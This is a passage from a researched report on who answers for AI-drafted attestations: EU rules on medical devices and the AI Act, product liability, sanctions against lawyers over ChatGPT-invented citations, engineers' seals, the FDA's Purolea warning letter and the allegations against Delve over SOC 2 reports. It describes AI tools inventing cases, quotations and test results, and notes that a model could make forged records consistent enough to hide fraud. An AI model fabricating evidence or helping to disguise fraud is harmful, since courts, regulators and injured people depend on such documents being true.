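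AI may also help a manufacturer hide fraud. PIP's fraud was visible because its records did not agree with one another. A manufacturer with a language model could produce purchase orders, delivery notes and batch records that all agree, and a certifier's tool that read only those documents would find nothing wrong. Asking the supplier how much it delivered would still expose the fraud, because the manufacturer does not control the answer.

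Unannounced visits can also reveal problems that a consistent file hides. After the PIP scandal, the EU's new medical-device regulation required notified bodies to make one at least every five years. The European Commission now proposes to cut them back. According to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement from the TÜV-Verband, the trade association of Germany's TÜV companies, the change would largely abolish unannounced production checks. Joachim Bühler, who runs the association, warned that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or got hurt. His members earn fees from audits, and the association also complains in the statement that the reform endangers notified bodies' finances. But if the proposal passes, certifiers will depend heavily on spotting warning signs, much as they did when TÜV Rheinland was auditing PIP.

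### Declarations of conformity under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the same system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider, meaning the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, must sign an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration gives the signer's name and function and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider must keep it up to date and available to authorities for ten years.

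A provider that draws up the declaration takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. This is true no matter who drafted the document. If an AI tool writes the technical file and invents a test, the provider can't shift that responsibility to the tool's vendor, although it may be able to sue the vendor under their contract.

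Notified bodies have a smaller role here than they had with breast implants. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, assess themselves, so if a hiring tool's declaration turns out to be false, there will usually be no outside certifier to sue. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, whose providers need a notified body unless they have fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a lift, follows that product's existing rules, which may require a notified body.

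Where the Act does require a notified body, that body has more power than TÜV Rheinland claimed to have had. It can examine the training data and demand further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. It must also take full responsibility for its subcontractors' work and, normally, carry liability insurance. The Act does not settle whether a person harmed by a badly certified system can sue the notified body, so the answer will probably depend on national law, as it did for Schmitt.

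The fines depend on what kind of falsehood it was:

- A company that gives a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover.
- A provider that breaks its main duties, which include drawing up a declaration for a system that actually complies, faces up to €15 million or 3%. Notified bodies face the same maximum for breaking theirs.
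- The Commission can fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% if they intentionally or negligently supply misleading information.

The higher figure is normally the limit. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €20 million for a misleading reply. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit on national fines is the lower figure, so a company with a turnover of €10 million would owe at most €100,000.

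The first of these rules covers information that is merely incorrect, so an AI-drafted reply that cites an invented test could qualify even if nobody at the company knew the test was invented. When authorities set the amount, they must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The rule applies only to replies to a request, so it would not cover a false statement that a company volunteered. None of the money goes to the people who relied on the statement.

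Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. Medical devices may be exempt from some of these duties. On December 3, 2026, when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the medical-device reform, the TÜV-Verband warned that the reform would mean fewer independent checks as well as exemptions from the AI Act.

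### The new Product Liability Directive

Injured people may have a stronger claim against manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault, even if nobody knew of the defect. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

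The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A false declaration of conformity could therefore help an injured user prove a defect.

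The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business, and companies and governments cannot claim under it. The US Navy could not have used such a law to recover what it spent checking its submarines, and the Australian government could not have used it over the Deloitte report.

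Suppose an AI tool certifies a fire alarm that nobody tested in a European laboratory. The alarm fails, and a fire injures a technician and destroys the laboratory's equipment. The technician can sue the alarm's manufacturer if the alarm was defective. The maintenance contractor sold a service, which the directive generally does not cover, so she would have to prove that the contractor was negligent. The directive does not cover the loss of the laboratory's equipment because it is business property.

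Her claim against the tool's vendor is more doubtful. She could argue that software which invents test results is defective. The vendor would reply that information in a certificate hurt her, and the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the older directive, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Unlike a newspaper column, software is now a product under the law, but no court has yet decided whether a false sentence it writes is a defect.

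Certifiers are not on the directive's list of liable companies, which covers manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain. The directive leaves national fault-based claims in place, so women could still bring cases like those against TÜV Rheinland. Those claims can also cover more than the directive does. The Cour de cassation accepted that women with PIP implants suffered compensable anxiety from living with the risk, even without symptoms. In February 2026 it held that awareness of a high risk is enough to establish anxiety damage, without proof that the person was anxious, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

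The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A claimant whose loss is only financial therefore still depends on national contract and negligence law. An injured claimant may depend on it too if the manufacturer has no money. The new directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, so victims of a case like PIP might again have to sue the certifier.

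## Professionals who sign what AI drafted: lawyers and engineers

French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable because a careful certifier would have noticed the missing gel, whatever its own auditors believed. American courts apply a similar standard to lawyers who sign court papers. The first prominent case involving AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In March 2023, in a New York federal court, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented.

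Steven Schwartz did the research, and Peter LoDuca signed the filing. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two men stood by them and submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

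Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main American legal databases at first published the fake opinion's full text, with links to other cases that didn't exist.

### The record since 2023

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 court decisions that deal with invented material in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His total excludes fake citations that nobody noticed. In February, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that the problem was "getting worse", but the numbers have since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits the decline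 mainly to better AI models. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, because many are now false quotations from real cases.

Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 1,492 US entries in the database in October, of which 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. Where the entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000, but some courts have gone much further:

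- In Oregon, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* had deleted fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that the cases had supported. The judge called this a coverup, and the financial penalties reached $110,204.
- In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
- A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.
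- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had collected 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents by October. Lawyers or their teams were involved in 18% of them. One of these lawyers, a prosecutor in a senior post at the Crown Prosecution Service, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

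The same year, the Court of Appeal considered a case of grievous bodily harm in which a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare a victim personal statement, which tells the judge how a crime has affected someone. The officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but they dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, adds that the force took the officer off frontline duty. The case concerned invented feeling more than invented law, so looking up citations would not have exposed a problem with the statement. Someone would have had to ask the mother whether it was true.

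### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer's signature an attestation. Anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This certification is to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the signer also attests to having made a reasonable inquiry.

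The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that this duty is personal, so a signer cannot delegate it to a colleague. It also held that courts could punish only the individual signer, not the law firm, as Casemine's *Individual Attorney Liability Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 Affirmed* explains. A 1993 amendment reversed the second holding, and firms now normally share responsibility. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Court held that the test is objective, so judges compare the signer's inquiry with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.

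Rule 11 differs from the False Claims Act, under which *SuperValu* made the defendant's own beliefs decisive. A lawyer who sincerely trusts ChatGPT has not knowingly lied, but she has broken Rule 11 if a reasonable lawyer would have looked up the cases. The consequences are also much milder, because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the signer and others like her, and doesn't allow triple damages.

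Appeals courts disagree about whether the objective test applies when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith in those cases because the lawyer has no chance to withdraw the paper, while the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, does not require it.

LoDuca failed even the stricter test, because he had not read any of the cases and knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. Castel held that signing without making any inquiry was "an act of subjective bad faith", as Legal Dive reports. A claimant under the False Claims Act could use similar reasoning against a manager who signs an AI-drafted certification unread, especially if she knows that the person who ran the tool lacked the necessary expertise. But the comparison is imperfect, because LoDuca was already on notice from Rule 11 that his signature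 meant he had checked.

### Five signatures on one brief

In February 2026, Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas applied the objective test to five lawyers who had signed the same papers in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* Lexos had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing a website's cursor. Lexos's technical expert used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the judge to exclude his evidence.

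Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over thirty years' experience, drafted the reply. He asked ChatGPT for helpful cases, and later told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request. Robinson listed eleven groups of errors in the brief. One cited case did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had presided over. Another case was real, but the appeals court had approved excluding expert evidence that relied on a wrong definition, the opposite of what the brief claimed.

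All five lawyers received a public reprimand, and Robinson set the other sanctions according to what each had done:

| Lawyer | Role | Checks before signing | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted the brief | Checked none of ChatGPT's citations | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checks at his firm |
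| Kenneth Kula | Senior counsel | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper | Local lawyer who filed it | Read it but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Junior associate | Made small edits, as instructed | None |

Only Seth knew that ChatGPT had supplied the cases. Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson answered that they could have declined to sign. The firm's ban came with no training or checking procedure and did not bind outside lawyers. Cooper paid less partly because he admitted that checking had been his duty. In a Delaware case, a judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

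Seth's mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the brief. Robinson was sympathetic, but pointed out that Seth could have asked for more time or asked his colleagues for help.

The other losses fell on parties that had signed nothing. Lexos was left with only three of the cases its brief had cited. Overstock's lawyers had found the errors, but Overstock could not recover its legal fees under Rule 11, which does not let a judge award them when she acts on her own initiative.

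### The engineer's seal

Licensed engineers in the US put a seal on their plans and reports to certify that they had "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". An engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not meet the definition.

NSPE's ethics board considered AI drafting in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to design changes to a site's water infrastructure and write a report on a groundwater contaminant there. The mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired, so A used AI for both.

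For the report, A gave the software the client's information, checked the key facts in the draft against journal articles and searched for copied wording. The client was satisfied with the report, except for thinking it read as if two people had written it. For the design, A used a drafting tool new to the market and gave the plans only a cursory review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

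The board allowed A to draft the report with AI because A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly. But it held that A should not have uploaded the client's private information without permission, and should have cited the technical sources. The board did not object to the use of AI for the design either, but it faulted A for sealing plans without keeping responsible charge of the tool and its output. The society does not license engineers, so its opinion is advice to them and to the state licensing boards.

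The board's acceptance of the report fits awkwardly with its own definition, since A reviewed text that software had already written. The board probably accepted it because A had observed the site for more than a year and made the engineering judgements separately from the drafting. In the design, the tool made engineering decisions when it set dimensions and left out safety features. An engineer who sets the constraints, rejects two of the tool's proposals and can defend the third has a good claim to responsible charge. An engineer who receives a complete set of plans and spends a weekend checking them may not, even if she catches every error, although a lawyer who did the same with a brief would satisfy Rule 11.

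The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors licenses engineers in the state. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) make engineers fully responsible for their work, however much AI contributed. Engineers must also keep records, including a tool's inputs and outputs, to prove that they were in charge. Under the state's rules, summarised in *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), an engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions behind the work. An investigator could test that fairly easily by asking the engineer why a pipe has a particular diameter.

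None of this applies to the company that made the drafting tool. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argued that people who design or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states adopted that view, a licensing board could discipline a vendor's engineers as well as the customer who sealed the plans.

### Disclose or verify

Courts and professional bodies have tried two remedies, requiring signers to disclose that they used AI and requiring them to confirm that they checked the result.

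Disclosure gives readers a reason to check the work more carefully. Engineer A's client might have examined the plans sooner if A had mentioned the new tool. In its discussion, the NSPE board treated disclosure as warranted because AI had fundamentally shaped the work, but it concluded that A had no duty to disclose unless the contract required it. In the Lexos case, Seth's four co-signers most needed to know. If he had told them, at least one would probably have checked the citations.

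The main objection to requiring disclosure is that it adds little if the signer must verify everything anyway. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule under which lawyers would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the thirteen public comments called the rule unnecessary, because lawyers already had to file accurate papers. The court dropped the rule and posted a reminder on its website instead.

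Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work. A judge learns almost nothing from a notice that appears on nearly every brief. Some signers may not realise that they have something to disclose if an AI answer appears above their ordinary search results. A declaration that no one used AI could do harm if it reassured readers, much as the firm's ban reassured Joe and Kula.

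Verification deals with the error itself, whether a person or a model made it. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The same objection applies here, since Florida's lawyers already had a duty to be accurate, and someone who signs briefs unread may sign this statement unread. But the statement is much more specific than a general duty, so a lawyer who has looked up nothing will find it hard to argue that she believed she had verified her citations.

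For court filings, a verification rule seems better than a disclosure rule, though disclosure matters more once someone has found a mistake. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit asked a lawyer to explain 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI until the court asked directly. The judges fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been candid.

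### Citations and safety arguments

These rules work for lawyers largely because citations are easy to check. Anyone can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and the non-profit Free Law Project has free tools that compare citations with court records. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but usually not more than an hour. The opposing side also has a strong incentive to check, and Overstock's lawyers found Seth's errors this way.

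A safety argument has no equivalent database. In Holloway's industrial control system, a signer could confirm that every test report was real and still miss a fourth hazard that nobody had listed. There may also be no opponent looking for mistakes, and a missing hazard may be discovered only through an accident. Courts could still require a reasonable inquiry, but people would disagree about what that means for hundreds of pages of engineering judgement. Experiments are needed to find out how well reviewers catch errors in AI-drafted safety arguments.

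The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for safety arguments than for briefs. If a signer can check only part of a document, a regulator that knows which hazards came from a model and which from an engineer can focus its own review on those the model proposed.

Responsible charge is also a better model than Rule 11 for this kind of document, because the signer has to take part while someone is still choosing the hazards and limits. The model is harder to apply to a large system, where one person may understand the software and another the machinery. North Carolina's rules require a qualified engineer for each discipline. Each engineer can answer for her own part, but nobody may be responsible for a hazard that arises where the parts meet unless someone also signs for the whole argument.

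## A drug maker that let AI agents write its quality documents

The NSPE ethics board accepted an AI-drafted report because the engineer who sealed it knew the subject well enough to find mistakes. The owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to help her follow federal drug manufacturing rules but did not know one of the most basic ones herself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in October 2025. Its warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cited the company for failing to review what the agents had written.

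The agents produced three kinds of document:

- Specifications set the limits that a drug must meet, for example on strength and purity.
- Procedures tell staff how to do a task, such as testing an ingredient.
- Master production and control records are the recipe that staff follow for every batch of a drug.

Legally, the recipe is close to an attestation. *Master production and control records*, a page of eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires one person to prepare the recipe and sign it by hand, and a second to check it independently and sign it too. FDA did not report whether anyone had signed Purolea's.

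Purolea had also skipped process validation, in which a company shows that its process reliably makes a drug that meets its specifications. When the investigators told the owner that this was required before distributing the drugs, she replied that she hadn't known, because her AI agent never told her. Hotha (2026), in *FDA's First cGMP Enforcement Action On AI Misuse In Drug Manufacturing*, prints her answer as a direct quotation, but FDA's letter only paraphrases it.

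### The duty to review

The main rule that FDA applied, 21 CFR 211.22(c), dates from 1978 and doesn't mention AI. Under eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), every drug maker must have a quality control unit that approves or rejects all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA held that Purolea broke this rule by not checking that the AI-generated documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules.

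The duty is to approve the documents, so a company can breach it even if they contain no errors. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, described Purolea's documents as "completely inaccurate", but FDA did not identify an error in any of them. FDA cited the missing validation as its example of overreliance on AI.

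If Purolea resumes making drugs and uses AI to help it follow the rules, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is broader than the 1978 rule, which covers only procedures and specifications. It also seems stricter than another rule in the same code, which requires companies to check computer output for accuracy but lets the amount of checking depend on the system's complexity and reliability. FDA did not cite that rule or make a similar allowance for Purolea. Nobody could formally clear every answer in a factory where staff ask an agent hundreds of questions a day, so the sensible reading is that the quality unit must clear whatever the company acts on.

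A company can't meet these duties by having a second agent check the first. *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, published by the consultancy The FDA Group, mentions anecdotes about firms that have AI generate their documents and then review its own output. The code lets automated equipment replace one of two people in a few tasks, such as calculating a batch's yield, but not in preparing the master record.

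Even a careful human reviewer might have missed Purolea's problem. A procedure for mixing a cream can be correct in every line but omit validation, and only a reader who already knows that validation is required will notice. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* connects the case with automation bias, the tendency to examine a document less closely when it looks complete and authoritative. Like the fourth hazard in Holloway's safety case, the missing validation can't be found by checking only what is on the page.

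The code requires everyone who makes drugs to be trained in good manufacturing practice, so the owner's explanation came close to admitting a further breach, though FDA did not cite one. Consultants must also have enough education, training or experience to advise on their subject, and the company must keep a record of their qualifications. An adviser who never mentioned process validation would have struggled to meet that standard. FDA did not treat the agent as a consultant, but it told the owner she should hire a qualified human consultant. A company that wanted to apply the same standard to software could test its agent on regulatory questions with known answers and keep the results.

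### Contractors and their AI

FDA wrote in the letter that it "regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer", referring to outside factories, testing laboratories, packagers and labellers. A drug's owner is responsible for the drug's quality regardless of its contracts, and the owner's quality unit must approve or reject drugs that another company makes for it.

A manufacturer can therefore get into trouble over AI it has never used. If an outside laboratory's AI tool invents a purity result and the manufacturer releases the batch, the manufacturer has to answer to FDA. The code allows it to accept a supplier's test report on an ingredient only if it does at least one identity test itself and periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. Purolea had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking their reliability, so an invented result could easily have gone undetected.

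Hotha, who runs a consultancy, suggests that manufacturers require contractors to disclose their use of AI and allow audits of it. For companies that buy AI tools, DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) recommends contract terms on validation and how the vendor makes changes. Such terms could help a manufacturer recover money from a contractor or vendor, but they would not satisfy FDA.

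FDA did not accuse the agent's vendor of anything, and it redacted what appears to be the product's name. Purolea's position was weaker than that of the doctors who used eClinicalWorks, because the doctors had relied on a certificate from a body whose job was to test the software for that purpose. There is no sign that anyone had certified Purolea's agent to give advice on drug manufacturing.

### Why the owner's ignorance was no defence

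Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it don't conform to good manufacturing practice. The definition does not depend on what anyone knew or whether the drug is harmful. Once FDA found that Purolea had distributed drugs without validating the manufacturing process, it did not need to show that a particular batch was bad or that the owner meant to break the rules.

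Company officers can even be guilty of a crime without knowing about the violation. The leading case, *United States v. Park* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1975), concerned rats and mice in a food warehouse. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore, and they still found contaminated food there when they returned in March 1972.

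Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the judge had not told the jury to look for wrongful action by Park himself.

The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. The Court held that the Act gives responsible officers a duty to seek out and correct violations, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. They don't have to show "awareness of some wrongdoing", a phrase from a 1943 ruling on which the Court relied. In that ruling, the Court had reasoned that customers largely can't protect themselves from bad food and drugs, so the risk should fall on those who can protect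 them.

Officers have a defence if they were "powerless" to prevent the violation, since the Act does not demand the impossible. The Court doubted that this would help Park. Even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses. FDA's letter about Philadelphia also undermined his claim that he could rely on his staff, because much the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

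An officer who delegates to an AI agent is in a position similar to Park's. She can't read everything the agent writes, but she can make sure a qualified person approves each procedure before anyone uses it. The defence of powerlessness would be more plausible if she had done that and the software had then altered an approved record in a way nobody could reasonably have detected. An owner who could have hired a consultant or read the rules, which are free online, would find it hard to claim powerlessness.

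The doctrine is harsh, and the Court itself called the duty "perhaps onerous". In 1948 the Senate voted to limit these crimes to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the change before the bill became law. The dissenting justices in *Park* agreed that the Act punishes something like negligence, but thought the trial judge had in effect told jurors to convict Park if they found him guilty, without explaining what would make him guilty. The penalties partly reflect the fact that the basic offence doesn't require knowledge. In 1975 a first offence carried up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, while one committed with intent to defraud or mislead carried up to three years and $10,000.

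Liability under the False Claims Act, by contrast, depends on what the defendant knew or suspected. If Purolea had sold its drugs to a government hospital and certified that it followed good manufacturing practice, the owner's sincere belief that her agent had covered every requirement could have protected her, at least until the investigators told her about process validation. Under the drug law, her explanation only confirms that she had not done the validation.

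### A new violation or an old one

FDA gave the AI findings their own heading, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". Hotha takes this to make misuse of AI a stand-alone deficiency and to show that FDA has moved from guidance on AI to enforcement.

Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that this misses the point, because Purolea had no working quality unit to review anything, whoever wrote it. His employer, Greenlight Guru, sells quality-management software, so it benefits if readers conclude they need a better quality system. But much of the letter supports him. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had not tested its finished drugs for harmful microbes, and had not properly tested ingredients at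 risk of a type of contamination that has killed people in several countries. Nobody had made sure staff reviewed batch records before the drugs went out. FDA also classed two products, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

Drug makers also commit many of these violations without using AI. The FDA Group says a common finding is that companies rely on suppliers' certificates without checking the suppliers. In September 2026, FDA's *Happy Farm Botanicals, Inc* (2026) cited a Maryland company under the same ingredient-testing rules.

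Nichols has the better argument about the law. The AI heading comes under the third of FDA's manufacturing violations, the failure of the quality unit, and the rule behind it would apply equally to procedures copied from a website. Richardson also thought that FDA objected to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI. But AI still mattered to how the failure happened. A company with no expertise once had trouble producing a full set of plausible specifications and procedures, and the attempt might have led it to ask for help. An agent can write them in minutes, so the owner may believe she has a quality system when she has only the paperwork.

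Purolea's letter was not the first FDA warning letter to mention AI, although an article on a manufacturing-compliance site is titled *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*. In February 2025 the FDA objected in *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) to software that the company promoted for diagnosing muscle, bone and nerve disorders with AI. That August it raised a similar objection in *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) to an app that looked for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts Purolea's letter as the fourth to mention AI.

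Earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether a product was a medical device that needed the agency's permission. Purolea's was the first about a company using AI as a compliance tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). Such cases are still rare. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a keyword search of warning letters and inspection reports, found five documents that mentioned AI. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations, and others were more serious.

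### What the letter did

In a warning letter, FDA sets out the violations it believes it has found and gives the company a chance to respond, in this case within 15 working days. The letter is not a fine, a conviction or a court ruling. No court has considered FDA's view that using unreviewed AI documents breaches the 1978 rule, although the rule's wording supports that reading.

Purolea had already promised to stop making and distributing drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market. FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications, and told it to be ready to notify customers and recall products if complaints or tests revealed a problem. The agency warned that it could go to court to seize products or obtain an injunction if the company did not correct the violations promptly.

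No seizure, injunction or prosecution had become public by early December 2026. That doesn't prove the matter is closed, since FDA cautions on its *Warning Letters* page that later dealings with a company may have changed the status of the issues in a letter. If Purolea resumed production and repeated the violations, prosecutors could use the letter against the company's owner much as they used the Philadelphia letter against Park.

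## Compliance reports allegedly written before the audit: Delve

The FDA faulted Purolea because nobody checked what its AI agents had written. Companies that store other people's data often hire an outside auditor to check their claims, so that customers don't have to take their word for it. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by two MIT dropouts, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of also writing the auditors' conclusions, before the auditors had seen any evidence. Delve denies this. No court or agency is known to have ruled on the accusations, so they remain allegations except for the points Delve has admitted.

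### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles. The standard is voluntary, but many large American customers expect their software suppliers to have a report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules, and only an independent firm of certified public accountants may issue one. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, the post that made the accusations, describes the main parts:

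- The auditor's report gives the overall conclusion.
- In management's assertion, the company promises that what it has stated is accurate.
- In the system description, the company describes its products and security measures.
- The final main part lists the company's controls, which are specific measures such as daily backups. In a full report, the auditor describes how it tested each control and what it found.

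In the document, the company attests that its security controls exist, and the auditor attests that it tested them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, such as three months, and includes detailed test results.

Suppose a company states that it backs up its data every day. An auditor might pick 25 days from the audit period, check the system's records for each, and write "no exceptions noted" if all 25 backups are there. A customer learns something from that result because the auditor chose the days and checked the records. If the company or its software supplier wrote the result, the customer is relying only on the company's own claim, even though the report carries an auditor's name.

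The accountants' rules require the auditor to be independent of the company and forbid it to take on management's responsibilities, because an auditor that designed the controls would be evaluating its own work. Software can collect the evidence, and a company can use a template to describe its systems. But the auditor must choose the tests, judge the evidence and reach the conclusion.

### The leaked reports

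DeepDelver published the accusations on March 18, 2026, according to *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, a note by the professional-services firm Boulay. The accusations rest largely on a leaked Delve spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Delve admitted the leak. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive told clients that human error had made the spreadsheet public but their reports were still valid.

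The best-known figure is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver got this figure by searching for a distinctive sentence about security software, which appeared in all but one report. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. These searches are good evidence of a shared template, but they don't show who wrote the auditors' conclusions. The security-software sentence comes from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to write.

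The evidence about the auditors' own part of the reports is more serious. DeepDelver alleges that all 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and results. In every one, the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, and the chances were independent, the probability that none of the 259 lost one would be:

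0.98^259 ≈ 0.005

That is about one in 190. Some of these start-ups may have had hardly any customers to lose, but that explanation would have to hold for all of them, and it would have to account for changes in key staff too. All 259 reports also allegedly listed cybersecurity insurance as untestable because there had been no cyber incidents. But an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.

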